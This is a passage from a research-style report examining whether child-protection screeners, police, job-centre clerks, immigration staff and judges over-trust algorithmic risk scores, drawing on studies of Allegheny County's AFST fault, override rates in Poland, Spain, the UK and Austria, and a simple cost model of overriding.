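The county had good reason to monitor its hotline. In late 2017, short of staff and facing more calls, screeners began sorting reports into piles by how serious they sounded, before searching the records or running the AFST. Some reports in the "likely not serious" pile turned out to be high-risk when someone ran the score, sometimes a week or two later. Frontline managers had not reported the problem, and the county admitted it was lucky to notice. It brought in extra support and began tracking how long each report waited for a score and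 a decision.

The county's monitoring checks whether workers looked at the score in time, but its meetings on overrides are about whether they agreed with it. A child may be in danger because nobody looked at the records, and the county can detect that by counting delays. But when a supervisor reads everything and then overrides the score to close a report, her override is counted whether her reasons are good or bad. To find out whether overrides are careless, the county would have to read the written reasons and follow what happened to the children.

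Such a review can also reveal faults in the tool, and the county has sometimes acted on staff objections. The tool's first version included a second model, which predicted whether someone would report the child again. The developers removed it from the second version, partly because its high scores made little sense to screeners. They also added the type of allegation as an input, at screeners' request. These changes came a few years before the interviews in which workers said their comments led nowhere. The county may have become less responsive in that time, or workers may have judged it by the replies they received to individual complaints.

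The workers were right that the county wanted more agreement with the score. It had chosen defaults over firmer rules because it feared giving the score too much power. But in 2019 it wrote that these "nudges" had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model", and that it was considering a stronger approach for very high and very low scores. A supervisor who heard the same message at a monthly meeting could reasonably have concluded that her managers wanted fewer overrides, even though the message was not a quota.

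Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledged in 2024 that some screeners felt pressured to follow the AFST, were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it, and thought their feedback was discounted. The department planned to offer a training module on how the tool works and to give individual feedback on which kinds of override improve or weaken decisions. If that feedback covers overrides that turned out well, supervisors would have evidence for the first time that they were right to close a high-risk report.

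## Do frontline workers themselves trust the scores too much?

Allegheny County's hotline workers told researchers that they doubted some scores, but people can be poor judges of their own trust in a machine, as the pilots in the simulator were. What workers do when a score is wrong is more revealing, and a software fault at the same hotline let researchers observe this. From its launch in August 2016 until February 2019, the AFST calculated some scores from faulty data, and the screeners did not know. They mostly did not follow the wrong scores blindly. The evidence for this is strong for scores that were too low but weak for those that were too high.

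### A fault that put wrong scores on the screen

During the fault, some of the AFST's searches of the county's records wrongly returned zero, so the model could score a family with four earlier reports as if it had none. The score would usually be too low, but the screener could still open the records herself and see all four reports.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score shown to the screener for each report (the shown score) with the score the same model produces from corrected data (the recalculated score). They analysed 11,802 reports submitted up to December 2017, leaving out those that the county had to investigate by law and those about families already under investigation.

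Among reports with shown scores of 11 to 15, the hotline's staff screened in for investigation almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low, and about 30 per cent of the rest. If staff had simply followed the shown score, they would have investigated both groups equally often. Some reports should have carried the "mandatory screen-in" label but showed a removal score more than 12 points too low. Staff investigated these about as often as reports that did carry the label.

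The investigators' decisions are consistent with this. Investigators do not see the score, yet among the families they visited with scores of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The low scores had evidently left something out. But investigators can read much of the same family history as screeners, so their view is not fully independent.

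This doesn't show that anyone noticed the fault. A screener who knows of four earlier reports may recommend an investigation without wondering why the score is only 13. The tool doesn't display the facts behind a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of those facts might have helped workers spot the zeros, but might also have led them to stop reading the original records.

### Forty-one false alarms

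Staff screened in 66 per cent of all the reports labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory only because of the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2022, using 10,946 reports, and showed that there were very few false alarms. The lower rate is therefore weak evidence that workers recognised them.

| | Label shown | Label not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated score called for the label | 891 | 1,958 |
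| Recalculated score did not call for it | 41 | 8,056 |

If the 57 per cent figure is based on about 41 reports, its margin of error is about 15 points in either direction, so the gap between 57 and 66 per cent may be due to chance.

A fairer test of over-trust is to compare the 41 wrongly labelled reports with similar reports that had no label. The wrongly labelled reports had about two and a half times the odds of going to an investigator, although with so few cases the difference did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance. Once investigated, they also seemed less likely to lead to services for the family. The researchers describe this as a slight tendency towards automation bias.

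Workers may also have followed the label without believing it, because closing a labelled report required a supervisor's approval. The only sign of automation bias in these data appears where disagreeing was hardest.

Much more often, the fault hid a label that should have appeared, which happened to 1,958 reports, more than two-thirds of those that qualified. Staff screened in these reports about as often as the ones that kept their label, so they largely avoided omission errors. The tool still helped them somewhat, because most of these reports showed fairly high scores, and only about a tenth of the scores were off by more than five points.

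Workers adjusted less for scores that were too high than for scores that were too low. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, which covers 14,475 reports from the period of the fault, compares reports with the same shown score and similar allegations. When the score was too low, staff were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate than when it was correct. When it was too high, they were less likely to investigate, but by under four points. Workers may find it harder to spot an inflated score, or they may consider a needless visit better than missing a child at risk.

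### What the fault cannot tell us

The fault did not occur at random, and it seems to have affected riskier families more. In a 2022 reanalysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues, among reports with the same recalculated score, those whose shown score was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of an investigation. If workers had been deferring to the shown score, a falsely low one should have made an investigation less likely. Workers probably acted on worrying features of these reports that neither score captured.

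This is good evidence against blind deference, but it does not measure how much wrong scores swayed people. A screener might have investigated 70 per cent of these families without seeing a score, but only 60 per cent after seeing scores that were too low. The scores would have misled her in one case in ten. She would still look careful in this comparison, because she investigated these families more often than others with the same score.

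The recalculated score is also only an estimate. It comes from the same model with better data, some of which is later information, such as a change in which adult the county regards as the alleged abuser. Suppose a screener sees a score of 18, the recalculated score is 12, and she sends an investigator because the caller heard a child screaming. In the analysis this looks like a commission error, although she may well be right. If she sends an investigator to a family with a recalculated score of 18, she appears to have avoided an error, even if the child was never in danger.

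So the fault tested whether workers could resist miscalculated scores when the correct facts were on another screen. The workers who complained about the AFST mostly described a harder problem, in which the tool calculates the score correctly but the score is still misleading. For example, the records may correctly include a father who is in jail and has no contact with his child, but a worker can discount him only if she knows how the family lives now.

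### Screeners who learned the job with the tool

Many of the workers in these studies had done the job for years before they began using the AFST. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who had never worked without a score would be as good at catching mistakes. That question matters more each year as experienced staff leave.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, the closest thing to a test, follows 76 screeners over three years and 28,736 reports. Eleven were senior, meaning they had handled at least 300 reports before the tool's launch and at least 300 after it. Another 16 had started since the launch, and the rest were temporary. After adjustment for the allegations and other features of a report, the chance of an investigation rose with each extra point on the score screeners saw, by about 0.8 percentage points when a senior screener took the call and 1.1 when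 a newer one did. From a score of 1 to a score of 20, the total rise is about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for newer ones.

Newer screeners also sent fewer reports for investigation overall than senior screeners did. The gap was nearly ten percentage points at the lowest scores and under four at the highest. Low scores may have reassured newer screeners more than senior ones. Or supervisors may have given senior screeners the more complicated calls, as some supervisors said they did.

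The fault helps to choose between these readings, and it favours the newer workers. If they were relying too heavily on the score, they should have been worse than senior screeners at correcting for scores that were too low. Their decisions did track the score more closely, but they corrected for these errors just as well. For reports without the mandatory label, a score that was too low was associated with a rise in investigations of 14 percentage points among senior screeners and 15 points among newer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

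The temporary screeners don't fit a simple link between experience and reliance on the score. They used the tool least often, yet their decisions followed the score about as loosely as the senior screeners' did. Perhaps people come to rely on a score only through regular use, or perhaps temporary staff took more guidance from supervisors.

Decisions also matched the scores more closely after the fault was repaired in February 2019. Each extra point was associated with a rise of 0.6 percentage points in the investigation rate during the fault, and 1.9 after the repair. This would be expected if staff were reading the files, because corrected scores agree with the files more often. But the county had also introduced its high-risk and low-risk protocols three months before the repair, and these gave staff a reason to follow the score whether or not they trusted it.

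### What caseworkers say when the score appears

Statistics like these don't show what workers were thinking. The transcripts that Eiermann and colleagues collected in Douglas County, Colorado, give a better idea, because they record what teams said as they opened the score. Each team went through the family's history, read the new report and discussed it before looking at the score. Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report, less than three of them on the discussion.

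When the score matched the team's view, someone would say it "sounds about right" and the team would move on to the next report. The researchers found no instance of a team questioning a score that supported its decision.

Middling scores frustrated people. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen showed the share of children at each score who later left home, which was under 5 per cent for scores below 9 and 35 per cent for a score of 20. A team could have used these percentages to decide how much risk justified an investigation, but nobody discussed them. The caseworkers had three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials.

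Teams discussed a score longest when they disagreed with it, and these discussions nearly always ended with an explanation of why the tool was wrong. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the family's troubles were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. Another team closed a report of neglect, also scored 19, after noting that the child was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had made it home from school.

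Some of these explanations were sound, since the model had no access to the current report. But several caseworkers wrongly assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised a score, when the Colorado model did not use criminal records. Discounting a high score for that reason is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. The decision may still be right, because even at a score of 20, about two-thirds of children were not expected to be removed from home within two years, and a team has to decide whether the current report needs an investigation now.

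In the two cases where the score did change a decision, the change was towards investigation. One was a report of physical abuse with a score of 16, where the team could not rule out that someone had caused the child's cuts. The other was a report of sexual abuse with a score of 20, and a caseworker said "I don't feel comfortable" about closing it. Eiermann and colleagues note a similar result in the county's larger trial, where teams that saw scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to close low-risk ones. A caseworker who fears missing an injured child more than making a needless visit has good reason to respond more to high scores than to low ones.

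The transcripts are limited evidence. The caseworkers knew researchers were recording them and may have wanted to sound independent. The researchers found no statistical link between scores and decisions, but the sample was small enough that they could have missed a moderate one. One team worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision to close a report "because of the score", so at least some of the pressure described at Allegheny's hotline was present here too.

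*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) also found a small influence, in a larger county in the western United States. The county's software could display the score in morning screening meetings but not in afternoon ones, so the study compared the two. It had about 130,000 records of children named in reports between 2020 and 2023, though its main estimates use fewer than 7,000. Teams with the score screened in fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the remaining low-risk families to a less intrusive assessment. The score made little difference to high-risk reports, and its influence faded over time even though teams consulted it more often.

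One of their results suggests that workers sometimes reacted to the display more than to the risk. The score came with a colour, and a tiny increase in predicted risk could change that colour from orange to red. Reports just above the threshold for red were more likely to go forward than reports just below it, although the families were almost equally risky. Most other colour changes had no such effect.

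This study calls for caution. Morning teams screened in 48 per cent of children and afternoon teams 37 per cent, although the average risk score was the same, so the meetings may have differed in ways unrelated to the tool. The abstract describes comparing the gap between morning and afternoon before and after the tool's launch, but according to the limitations section, unreliable time records made that comparison impossible. The study is a working paper, and Vaithianathan also helped develop the AFST.

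Workers may look at a score even when they are free to ignore it. In a field experiment on 4,681 reported families, described in *Better Together?* (2025), teams chose to consult the score in at least 73 per cent of decisions.

### Experiments on officials, police officers and judges

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three controlled experiments in the Netherlands, with between 605 and 1,345 participants each, to test whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), they describe giving participants a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The first group did not follow the prediction more often than the second.

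The second experiment repeated this test and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for accepting an algorithm's advice when it confirms what one already believes. VU Amsterdam's *How does AI affect decision makers in the public sector?* distinguishes this from automation bias.

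The first two experiments tested members of the public. The third tested 1,345 civil servants and again found no automation bias. This time it found no selective adherence either. The researchers suggest that the childcare-benefits scandal, which had recently reached its peak, had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public in training, or may have guessed what the experiment was about. We can't tell from the result which explanation is right.

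These experiments define automation bias as deferring to an algorithm more than to a human expert. By this measure, a caseworker who gives too much weight to any official-looking advice would show no automation bias, though she could still over-trust a risk score. The experiments are therefore better evidence against a special trust in algorithms than against over-trust in general.

Police officers in the Netherlands also trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement, Selten and colleagues found in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023). They showed officers a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where or how to police. Explanations of the recommendations had no effect on officers' trust. The researchers conclude that officers who rely on their own judgement can reject a faulty recommendation, but can also reject a good one that would have corrected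 their prejudice.

Judges have used risk scores for longer than most caseworkers have, mainly in bail and sentencing decisions. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research published mostly between 2010 and 2025 and concluded that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance". Judges often overrode the scores, which had at most modest effects on their decisions. In one study, the scores' influence shrank over time. In laboratory studies, people who saw a score predicted better than people who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone, which suggests that they gave the score too little weight.

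The review synthesizes selected studies rather than searching the literature systematically, and most of the evidence is American. Its conclusion also relies heavily on average effects. If some judges follow bad scores and others ignore good ones, the average effect of a score could be close to zero while both kinds of error are common. Eiermann and colleagues also point out that judges have a status that call screeners lack. When a judge departs from a score, an analytics team does not usually discuss it the following month. Judges can therefore show how professionals treat scores when disagreeing has few consequences, but not how screeners treat them under that kind of scrutiny.

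### Why the simulator and the hotline give different answers

The students in Linda Skitka's simulator followed most of the wrong prompts they received. Hotline screeners and Colorado caseworkers were much less compliant. Several differences between the settings could explain this, and no study has yet varied them one at a time.

The first explanation De-Arteaga and colleagues give is access to other information. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Skitka's students had reliable gauges too, but no reason to look at them before the aid prompted them. By the time a score appears, an Allegheny screener has already taken the call and searched the records, and a Colorado team has already discussed the case, so they have a view of their own. A worker who sees the score first may read the file to find out why the number is high rather than to decide how worrying the file is.

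Time probably matters too. The students had several tasks to do at once, and earlier research links time pressure and complex tasks to over-reliance. An Allegheny screener spends 25 to 35 minutes on a typical call and its paperwork. In the western county studied by Haim and Vaithianathan, teams discussed up to four reports in an hour. Both paces are busy but leave time to read a family's history. An office with half the staff might get different results from the same tool and similar workers.

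Training before the tool arrived is a less well-supported explanation than it first seemed, because newer Allegheny screeners coped with the fault as well as senior ones did. But the newer screeners worked with colleagues and supervisors who had learned to judge a report without a score. The comparison does not show what would happen at a hotline where nobody knew how to do that.

Workers' existing beliefs help explain why field studies can find so little deference to the scores even though harm is still possible. The Colorado teams examined scores that contradicted their own views and accepted scores that agreed with them. The Dutch police officers did much the same. Workers with this habit are good at catching a tool's mistakes only when they wouldn't make the same mistakes themselves.

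Suppose a mother's former partner has reported her ten times during a custody dispute, and none of the reports was substantiated. Those reports raise her score to 18. A screener who sees ten reports and thinks "there must be something in it" will take the score as confirmation and become surer than she should be. She had already reached that view herself, so she has not deferred to the tool. Nobody would record an override, and the screener could truthfully say that she had used her own judgement.

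None of these experiments involved housing workers, whose chances of catching a mistake vary a great deal. An outreach worker who has visited a man in an abandoned house has her own evidence against a score of 3, while an assessor meeting him for the first time in an office has almost none. If the assessor accepts the 3, she may be relying on it more than its accuracy justifies, but this would not be automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it.

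## What can override rates in other public programmes tell us?

An agency can easily count how often its workers override a score, but it cannot see whether those who accept one believe it. Clerks in Polish job centres overrode their profiling tool in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, and Spanish police kept their tool's score in about 95 per cent. These rates are good evidence that the scores largely settled the decisions. They do not show that the clerks and officers trusted the scores too much, because the same rate can result from an accurate tool, workers who believe it too readily, or workers who are deterred from disagreeing. The UK Home Office and the Austrian employment service offer no usable rate, but their rules show what a worker has to do to reject a recommendation.

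### Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored each entry from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a publication on technology and human rights. The clerk had to choose from fixed answers. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* counts 22 of them for a question about the main obstacle to returning to work. The tool put 2 per cent of people in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III.

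Clerks could accept or refuse the profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics indicating that they refused it in just under 1 in 100 cases. The main reason was that they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The Ministry of Labour had introduced the tool as advisory but also wanted job centres to decide more uniformly, so clerks could reasonably have thought that the ministry preferred few overrides. It is unclear what clerks had to write down when they refused a profile, or whether they could move people up as easily as down.

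Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that unemployed people depended heavily on the clerks' judgement because profiling left them without a right of appeal.

Whether a 1 per cent override rate is too low depends on how many profiles were wrong. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, each a choice between two options, so that overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects it. If 100 are wrong and workers override ten, at least 90 errors remain. If only five are wrong and workers override exactly those five, no errors remain, even though the override rate is only 0.5 per cent.

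| Wrong recommendations, of 1,000 | Overrides | Fewest wrong final decisions | Most wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 110 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

A higher rate is not necessarily better either. Workers who override 100 recommendations could correct every error or, if they pick the wrong cases, double the number of errors. With three profiles, as in Poland, a clerk could also correctly reject one profile but replace it with another wrong one.

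Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the Polish tool failed basic methodological standards. Its data were unreliable, and its designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analyses. These faults don't show how many profiles were wrong, but they make it hard to believe that 99 per cent were right. If just 5 per cent were wrong, clerks who overrode 1 per cent left at least four-fifths of the errors in place.

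The ministry therefore over-trusted the profiles, relying on them more than their design justified. The evidence about the clerks mostly concerns time and fear, and gives little reason to think they had much faith in the profiles. The government has since scrapped the system.

### Spain

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to identify women at risk of repeated domestic violence. An officer asks the woman a series of questions and enters her answers, and the software scores her risk from negligible to extreme. Her protection depends on the score. At the lowest levels officers occasionally check on her discreetly, and at the highest they give her an alarm button, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

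Officers can raise a score by hand if they think the danger is greater. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 study which found that officers kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases. Spanish officials gave about the same figure ten years later, in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). This may mean officers' habits had barely changed, or that the officials were repeating the old figure.

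If officers can only raise a score, the other 5 per cent are all cases where they thought the tool had underestimated the danger. An officer who thought a score was too high could not record that view, and the case would count as agreement. The rate therefore gives some information about possible omission errors but almost none about commission errors.

It is also hard to decide which scores were wrong. According to Spain's Interior Ministry, about 8 per cent of the women with a negligible score and 14 per cent of those with a low score later reported further harm. Their scores were not necessarily wrong, because a low score means only that harm is unlikely, and the model may have predicted harm for 14 per cent of that group. Whether a 14 per cent risk should count as "low" and bring only light protection is a policy choice, which accuracy tests cannot settle.

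The figures on deaths are similarly hard to interpret. Current or former partners have killed at least 247 women since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, The New York Times found that 55 of the women had negligible or low scores. To judge the tool from this, we would need to know what share of all assessed women had such scores. If it was 80 per cent, women with higher scores were much more likely to be killed, even though they made up less than half of the deaths reviewed. The figures also do not show how many officers in those 55 cases had doubts, or had evidence that should have raised some.

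*Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by Eticas, which also examined Allegheny County's housing tool, concludes from the 95 per cent figure that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. According to an elDiario.es article on the AI Incident Database, the ministry replied that the audit lacked rigour because it rested on 31 interviews, against more than five million assessments since 2007. That is a fair objection to generalising from the interviews, but it does not affect the 95 per cent figure, which officials themselves have given.

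Eticas' conclusion still goes further than the figure supports. Officers had just heard the woman's answers, so they might often have reached the same assessment as the tool on their own. They may also have known that raising a score would commit their station to more protection than it had staff for. That would be a cost of disagreeing, although none of these accounts shows that it influenced anyone.

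In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the programme after questions about its effectiveness, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The 95 per cent figure describes the earlier system.

### The UK Home Office

The Home Office's tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), applies rules to case records and produces a prioritised list of recommendations about which immigration action staff should consider next. It is less of a risk score than the other tools here, but a worker who disagrees with it faces the same problem.

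A member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, that it sets no targets for either and encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, according to the regulator's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024). However, Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the Home Office disclosed, reports that officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. The campaign group argues that this design pushes officials towards accepting.

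Both accounts could be true. A manager can sincerely encourage rejections while the software makes rejecting a recommendation slower than accepting it. If an official handles 60 recommendations a day and needs two minutes to explain each rejection, rejecting half of them would add an hour of work. An official with slight doubts about a recommendation at the end of the afternoon might therefore accept it to save time rather than because they trust the software.

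The difference in effort may be smaller than it looks, because after an official accepts a recommendation, someone still has to enter the action in the main casework system for it to happen. That adds work to accepting for an official who intends to act. But an official who is unsure could accept and then do nothing, so a high acceptance rate would exaggerate how often people followed the tool.

The two sides also disagree about the tool's purpose. Privacy International found training materials that refer to recommendations on bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme, which covers the residence rights of EU citizens. The Home Office says IPIC recommends only which case to take up next and does not advise on whether to grant bail or an application. How much harm a wrongly accepted recommendation could do depends on who is right. The ICO accepted the Home Office's description,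 but it was ruling on whether the department could withhold documents and did not examine how staff used the tool.

In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC's use of migrants' data. It is unclear whether the ICO has ruled on the complaint, or how often staff reject IPIC's recommendations.

### How a small cost changes a decision

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how extra paperwork affects overrides. A worker believes that a score has probability *q* of being wrong. Overriding a wrong score is worth *B* to her, and overriding a right one does harm that she values at *H*. Overriding also takes more time and writing than accepting and brings more scrutiny, an extra burden that she values at *c*. *B*, *H* and *c* are on the worker's own scale, so the client or the agency might choose different values.

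Her expected gain from overriding is *qB* − (1 − *q*)*H* − *c*. She overrides when this is greater than zero, which means when

*q* > (*H* + *c*) / (*B* + *H*)

Let *B* be 10 and *H* be 5. If overriding adds no burden (*c* = 0), the threshold is 5/15, so she overrides whenever she thinks the score has more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong. If *c* rises to 4, the threshold becomes 9/15, or 0.6. A worker who thinks the score has an even chance of being wrong would override it when *c* is 0 and follow it when *c* is 4, even though her trust in it hasn't changed. Once *c* reaches 10, she gains nothing by overriding, even if she is certain the score is wrong.

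Fear of blame can have the same effect without any paperwork. A worker who expects trouble if her override turns out badly will assign *H* a higher value. Raising *H* from 5 to 15 while *c* stays at zero gives a threshold of 15/25, or 0.6 again. The Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors may have worked this way.

Suppose a worker receives 100 recommendations. She thinks ten of them have an 80 per cent chance of being wrong, 30 have a 50 per cent chance and 60 have a 10 per cent chance. If overriding is no more burdensome than accepting, she overrides the 40 in the first two groups. Any of three different changes would reduce that number to ten.

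| Change | Threshold | Overrides per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 40 |
| Overriding now costs 4 | 0.6 | 10 |
| The worker's doubts are half as strong | 1/3 | 10 |
| A better tool cuts the 30 even-chance cases to a 10 per cent chance | 1/3 | 10 |

If her original estimates were right, about 15 of the 30 recommendations she no longer overrides are wrong, whether she stopped because disagreeing became more burdensome or because she trusts the tool too much. If she stopped because the tool improved, about three are wrong. An agency that saw only the fall in overrides from 40 per cent to 10 per cent could not tell whether its tool had improved or its workers had stopped challenging its mistakes.

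The model assumes that the worker has looked at the case and formed a view, so it leaves out the time this takes, which mattered in Poland. A clerk who has no time to consider a profile has no estimate of *q* to compare with any threshold, and so cannot tell whether she disagrees.

### Austria

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, gave its advisers an explicit right to correct its jobseeker model, AMAS. The model put unemployed people in the "high" group if it estimated their chance of at least three months of unsubsidised work in the next seven at 66 per cent or more. It put them in the "low" group if it estimated their chance of at least six months of such work in the next 24 at under 25 per cent. Everyone else was "medium". *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System* (Marte-Huainigg, 2020), a set of training slides for AMS staff, gives the example of a 42-year-old electrical engineer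 in Salzburg, whose respective chances of 25 and 36 per cent put him in the medium group.

People in the high group would get relatively little contact with an adviser, and people in the medium group would get more. The AMS planned to offer people in the low group intensive support from outside organisations. The model did not include motivation, addiction, debts or housing, so an adviser could easily know something important that was missing from it.

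The adviser could move a client to a higher or lower group, and the form had a field for her reasons. But for some clients a fixed rule determined the group (everyone under 18 went into the medium group, for example), and a separate review of the client's prospects could override the adviser's view. If a client disagreed with the adviser's assessment, the adviser had to record that too.

However, advisers' corrections did not count towards the agency's performance targets, which in 2020 used only the group the computer had calculated, according to Marte-Huainigg's slides. One target measured how well training worked for the medium group. If an adviser moved a man from medium to low because of an addiction the model could not detect, the man's results would presumably still have counted towards the medium group. This stopped offices from improving their figures by reclassifying people, but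 it also meant that justified corrections did not improve them.

The AMS published enough about its model's accuracy to suggest what a sensible override rate might be. Of every 100 people whom the model gave at most a 25 per cent chance when they became unemployed, no more than 15 went on to find six months of work, according to the AMS's *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter to Austria's equal-treatment ombudsman. If 15 did, an adviser with perfect foresight would have moved those 15 out of the low group, and one who moved a single person would have missed at least 14. Real advisers cannot foresee who will find work, so the best achievable rate might be well below 15 per cent. In the letter, the AMS told the ombudsman that advisers should question the calculation and correct it where necessary.

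No one could find out how often advisers would have overridden AMAS scores under normal conditions. The AMS ran AMAS as a pilot and planned to make it compulsory in January 2021, but the data protection authority banned it from that date. The dispute was then partly about whether an adviser's final say was enough to make the decision a human one. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, held in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) that it was not. Under EU data-protection law, a score can count as an automated decision if it largely determines what happens next, even when a person formally decides.

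The court was following a European ruling on a case in which banks almost always refused loans to people with poor credit scores. Override rates can help show whether a score is deciding the outcome. If workers follow a score in 99 cases out of 100, there is reason to suspect that it is, whatever they think of the score. The rate is much weaker evidence about whether they believe the score, but the legal test does not depend on that.

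The highest court sent the case back because the lower court had not established how advisers would use the score. In September 2025 the lower court ruled for the AMS. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the judges relied on the advisers' training, their authority to depart from the score and the fact that the software could not overwrite their corrections. The AMS said its offices also tracked corrections so they could step in if advisers routinely accepted the computer's result. Allegheny's hotline workers, by contrast, thought their managers were watching for too many overrides.

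PPC Land's account of the ruling contains no override rate. The safeguards it describes allow independent judgement, but the Polish clerks could also refuse a profile and hardly ever did. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS's victory had no practical effect, because the AMS had already had to delete the data and the project is over.

### What an agency would need to record

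An agency that wanted to interpret its override rate would need several other kinds of data.

| Data | What the data would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The worker's own decision and confidence, recorded before the score appears | Whether she agreed with the score or gave way to it |
| The original score and every change, with its direction and the person who made it | Which scores workers distrust, and whether they correct only one kind of error |
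| Time spent accepting and overriding, and any review or complaint that followed | The cost of disagreeing |
| Workers' anonymous estimates of the tool's accuracy, compared with its tested accuracy | Whether they believe the score too much or too little |
| An independent review of randomly chosen cases, both accepted and overridden | How often the tool and the overrides were wrong |

The random sample has to include cases where workers accepted the tool's score. If an agency reviews only overrides, it will find the mistakes workers made by disagreeing with the tool but miss those they made by agreeing with it. The reviewers should also judge each case without seeing the score, or they may defer to it themselves.

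Even with all these records, an agency might struggle to tell whether staff accept a score because they trust it or because disagreeing takes effort, since people who find it tiresome to disagree may come to say that the score is usually right. A trial would be more convincing. The Home Office could drop the written explanation for rejections in some randomly chosen teams and keep it in others, with the same rules and a similar mix of cases. If rejections rose in the teams that no longer had to explain them, the reviewers could check whether the extra rejections were good.

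Later events are a poor substitute for such a review. If a Spanish officer raises a woman's score and the extra protection keeps her safe, her original low score will look correct.

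## Are decisions better or fairer when workers depart from the score?

Decisions are sometimes better or fairer when workers depart from the score. In the best experiment so far, children came to less harm when child-protection teams could see a score and were free to ignore it. No group in that experiment had to follow the score, though, so it does not directly show that the freedom to disagree helped. The evidence on racial fairness is mixed. Staff at Allegheny County's child-maltreatment hotline made less unequal decisions than the score alone would have produced, while bail judges in Kentucky departed from recommendations in ways that made outcomes more unequal.

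### The case for holding workers to the score

Staff in King County thought that clients did better when their case managers had time to argue for them. A rule that nobody may depart from the score removes that advantage. Two homeless men with the same illnesses and the same number of years outside then have the same chance of a flat, even if one man's case manager writes persuasive letters and the other's started last week. The rule also protects people whom no worker is arguing for. An official who hears a moving account of one client seldom hears about the person who would lose a place if the official made an exception.

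People who decide case by case can also be inconsistent without meaning to be. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied bail hearings for minor offences in Harris County, Texas. Simple formulas could describe most of the judges' decisions, so the judges behaved much like a scoring tool. But in some cases the judges differed substantially, and similar defendants got unequal treatment.

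Allegheny County's hotline had comparable problems before it introduced the AFST. Screeners could look up a family's records, but the county gave them little guidance on how to weigh what they found and could not check whether they had looked, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. Screeners also rarely learned what happened to a family afterwards, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. The researchers compared 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 reports both before and after the tool was introduced. Before the tool, some screeners recommended investigation far more often for Black families than for white ones. Afterwards, the screeners differed much less from one another.

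Workers also miss maltreated children when they decide without a score. In *Better Together?*, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills calculate that most California children whom investigators confirmed as maltreated for the first time had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. A flawed score should be compared with that record rather than with the decisions of an ideal caseworker.

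*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) is broadly sympathetic to workers, but it summarises earlier research as finding that algorithms predict more accurately than people on many tasks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a simple explanation. A tool uses only recorded facts, but it weighs them the same way every time. A judge can also use facts that nobody recorded, such as signs of remorse, but reacts to things that reveal little about risk, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. Departing from the score helps only if the extra information improves the judge's decisions more than these reactions worsen them.

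Many judges' decisions do not seem to be better or fairer when they depart from the score. Economists who studied one set of bail courts found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

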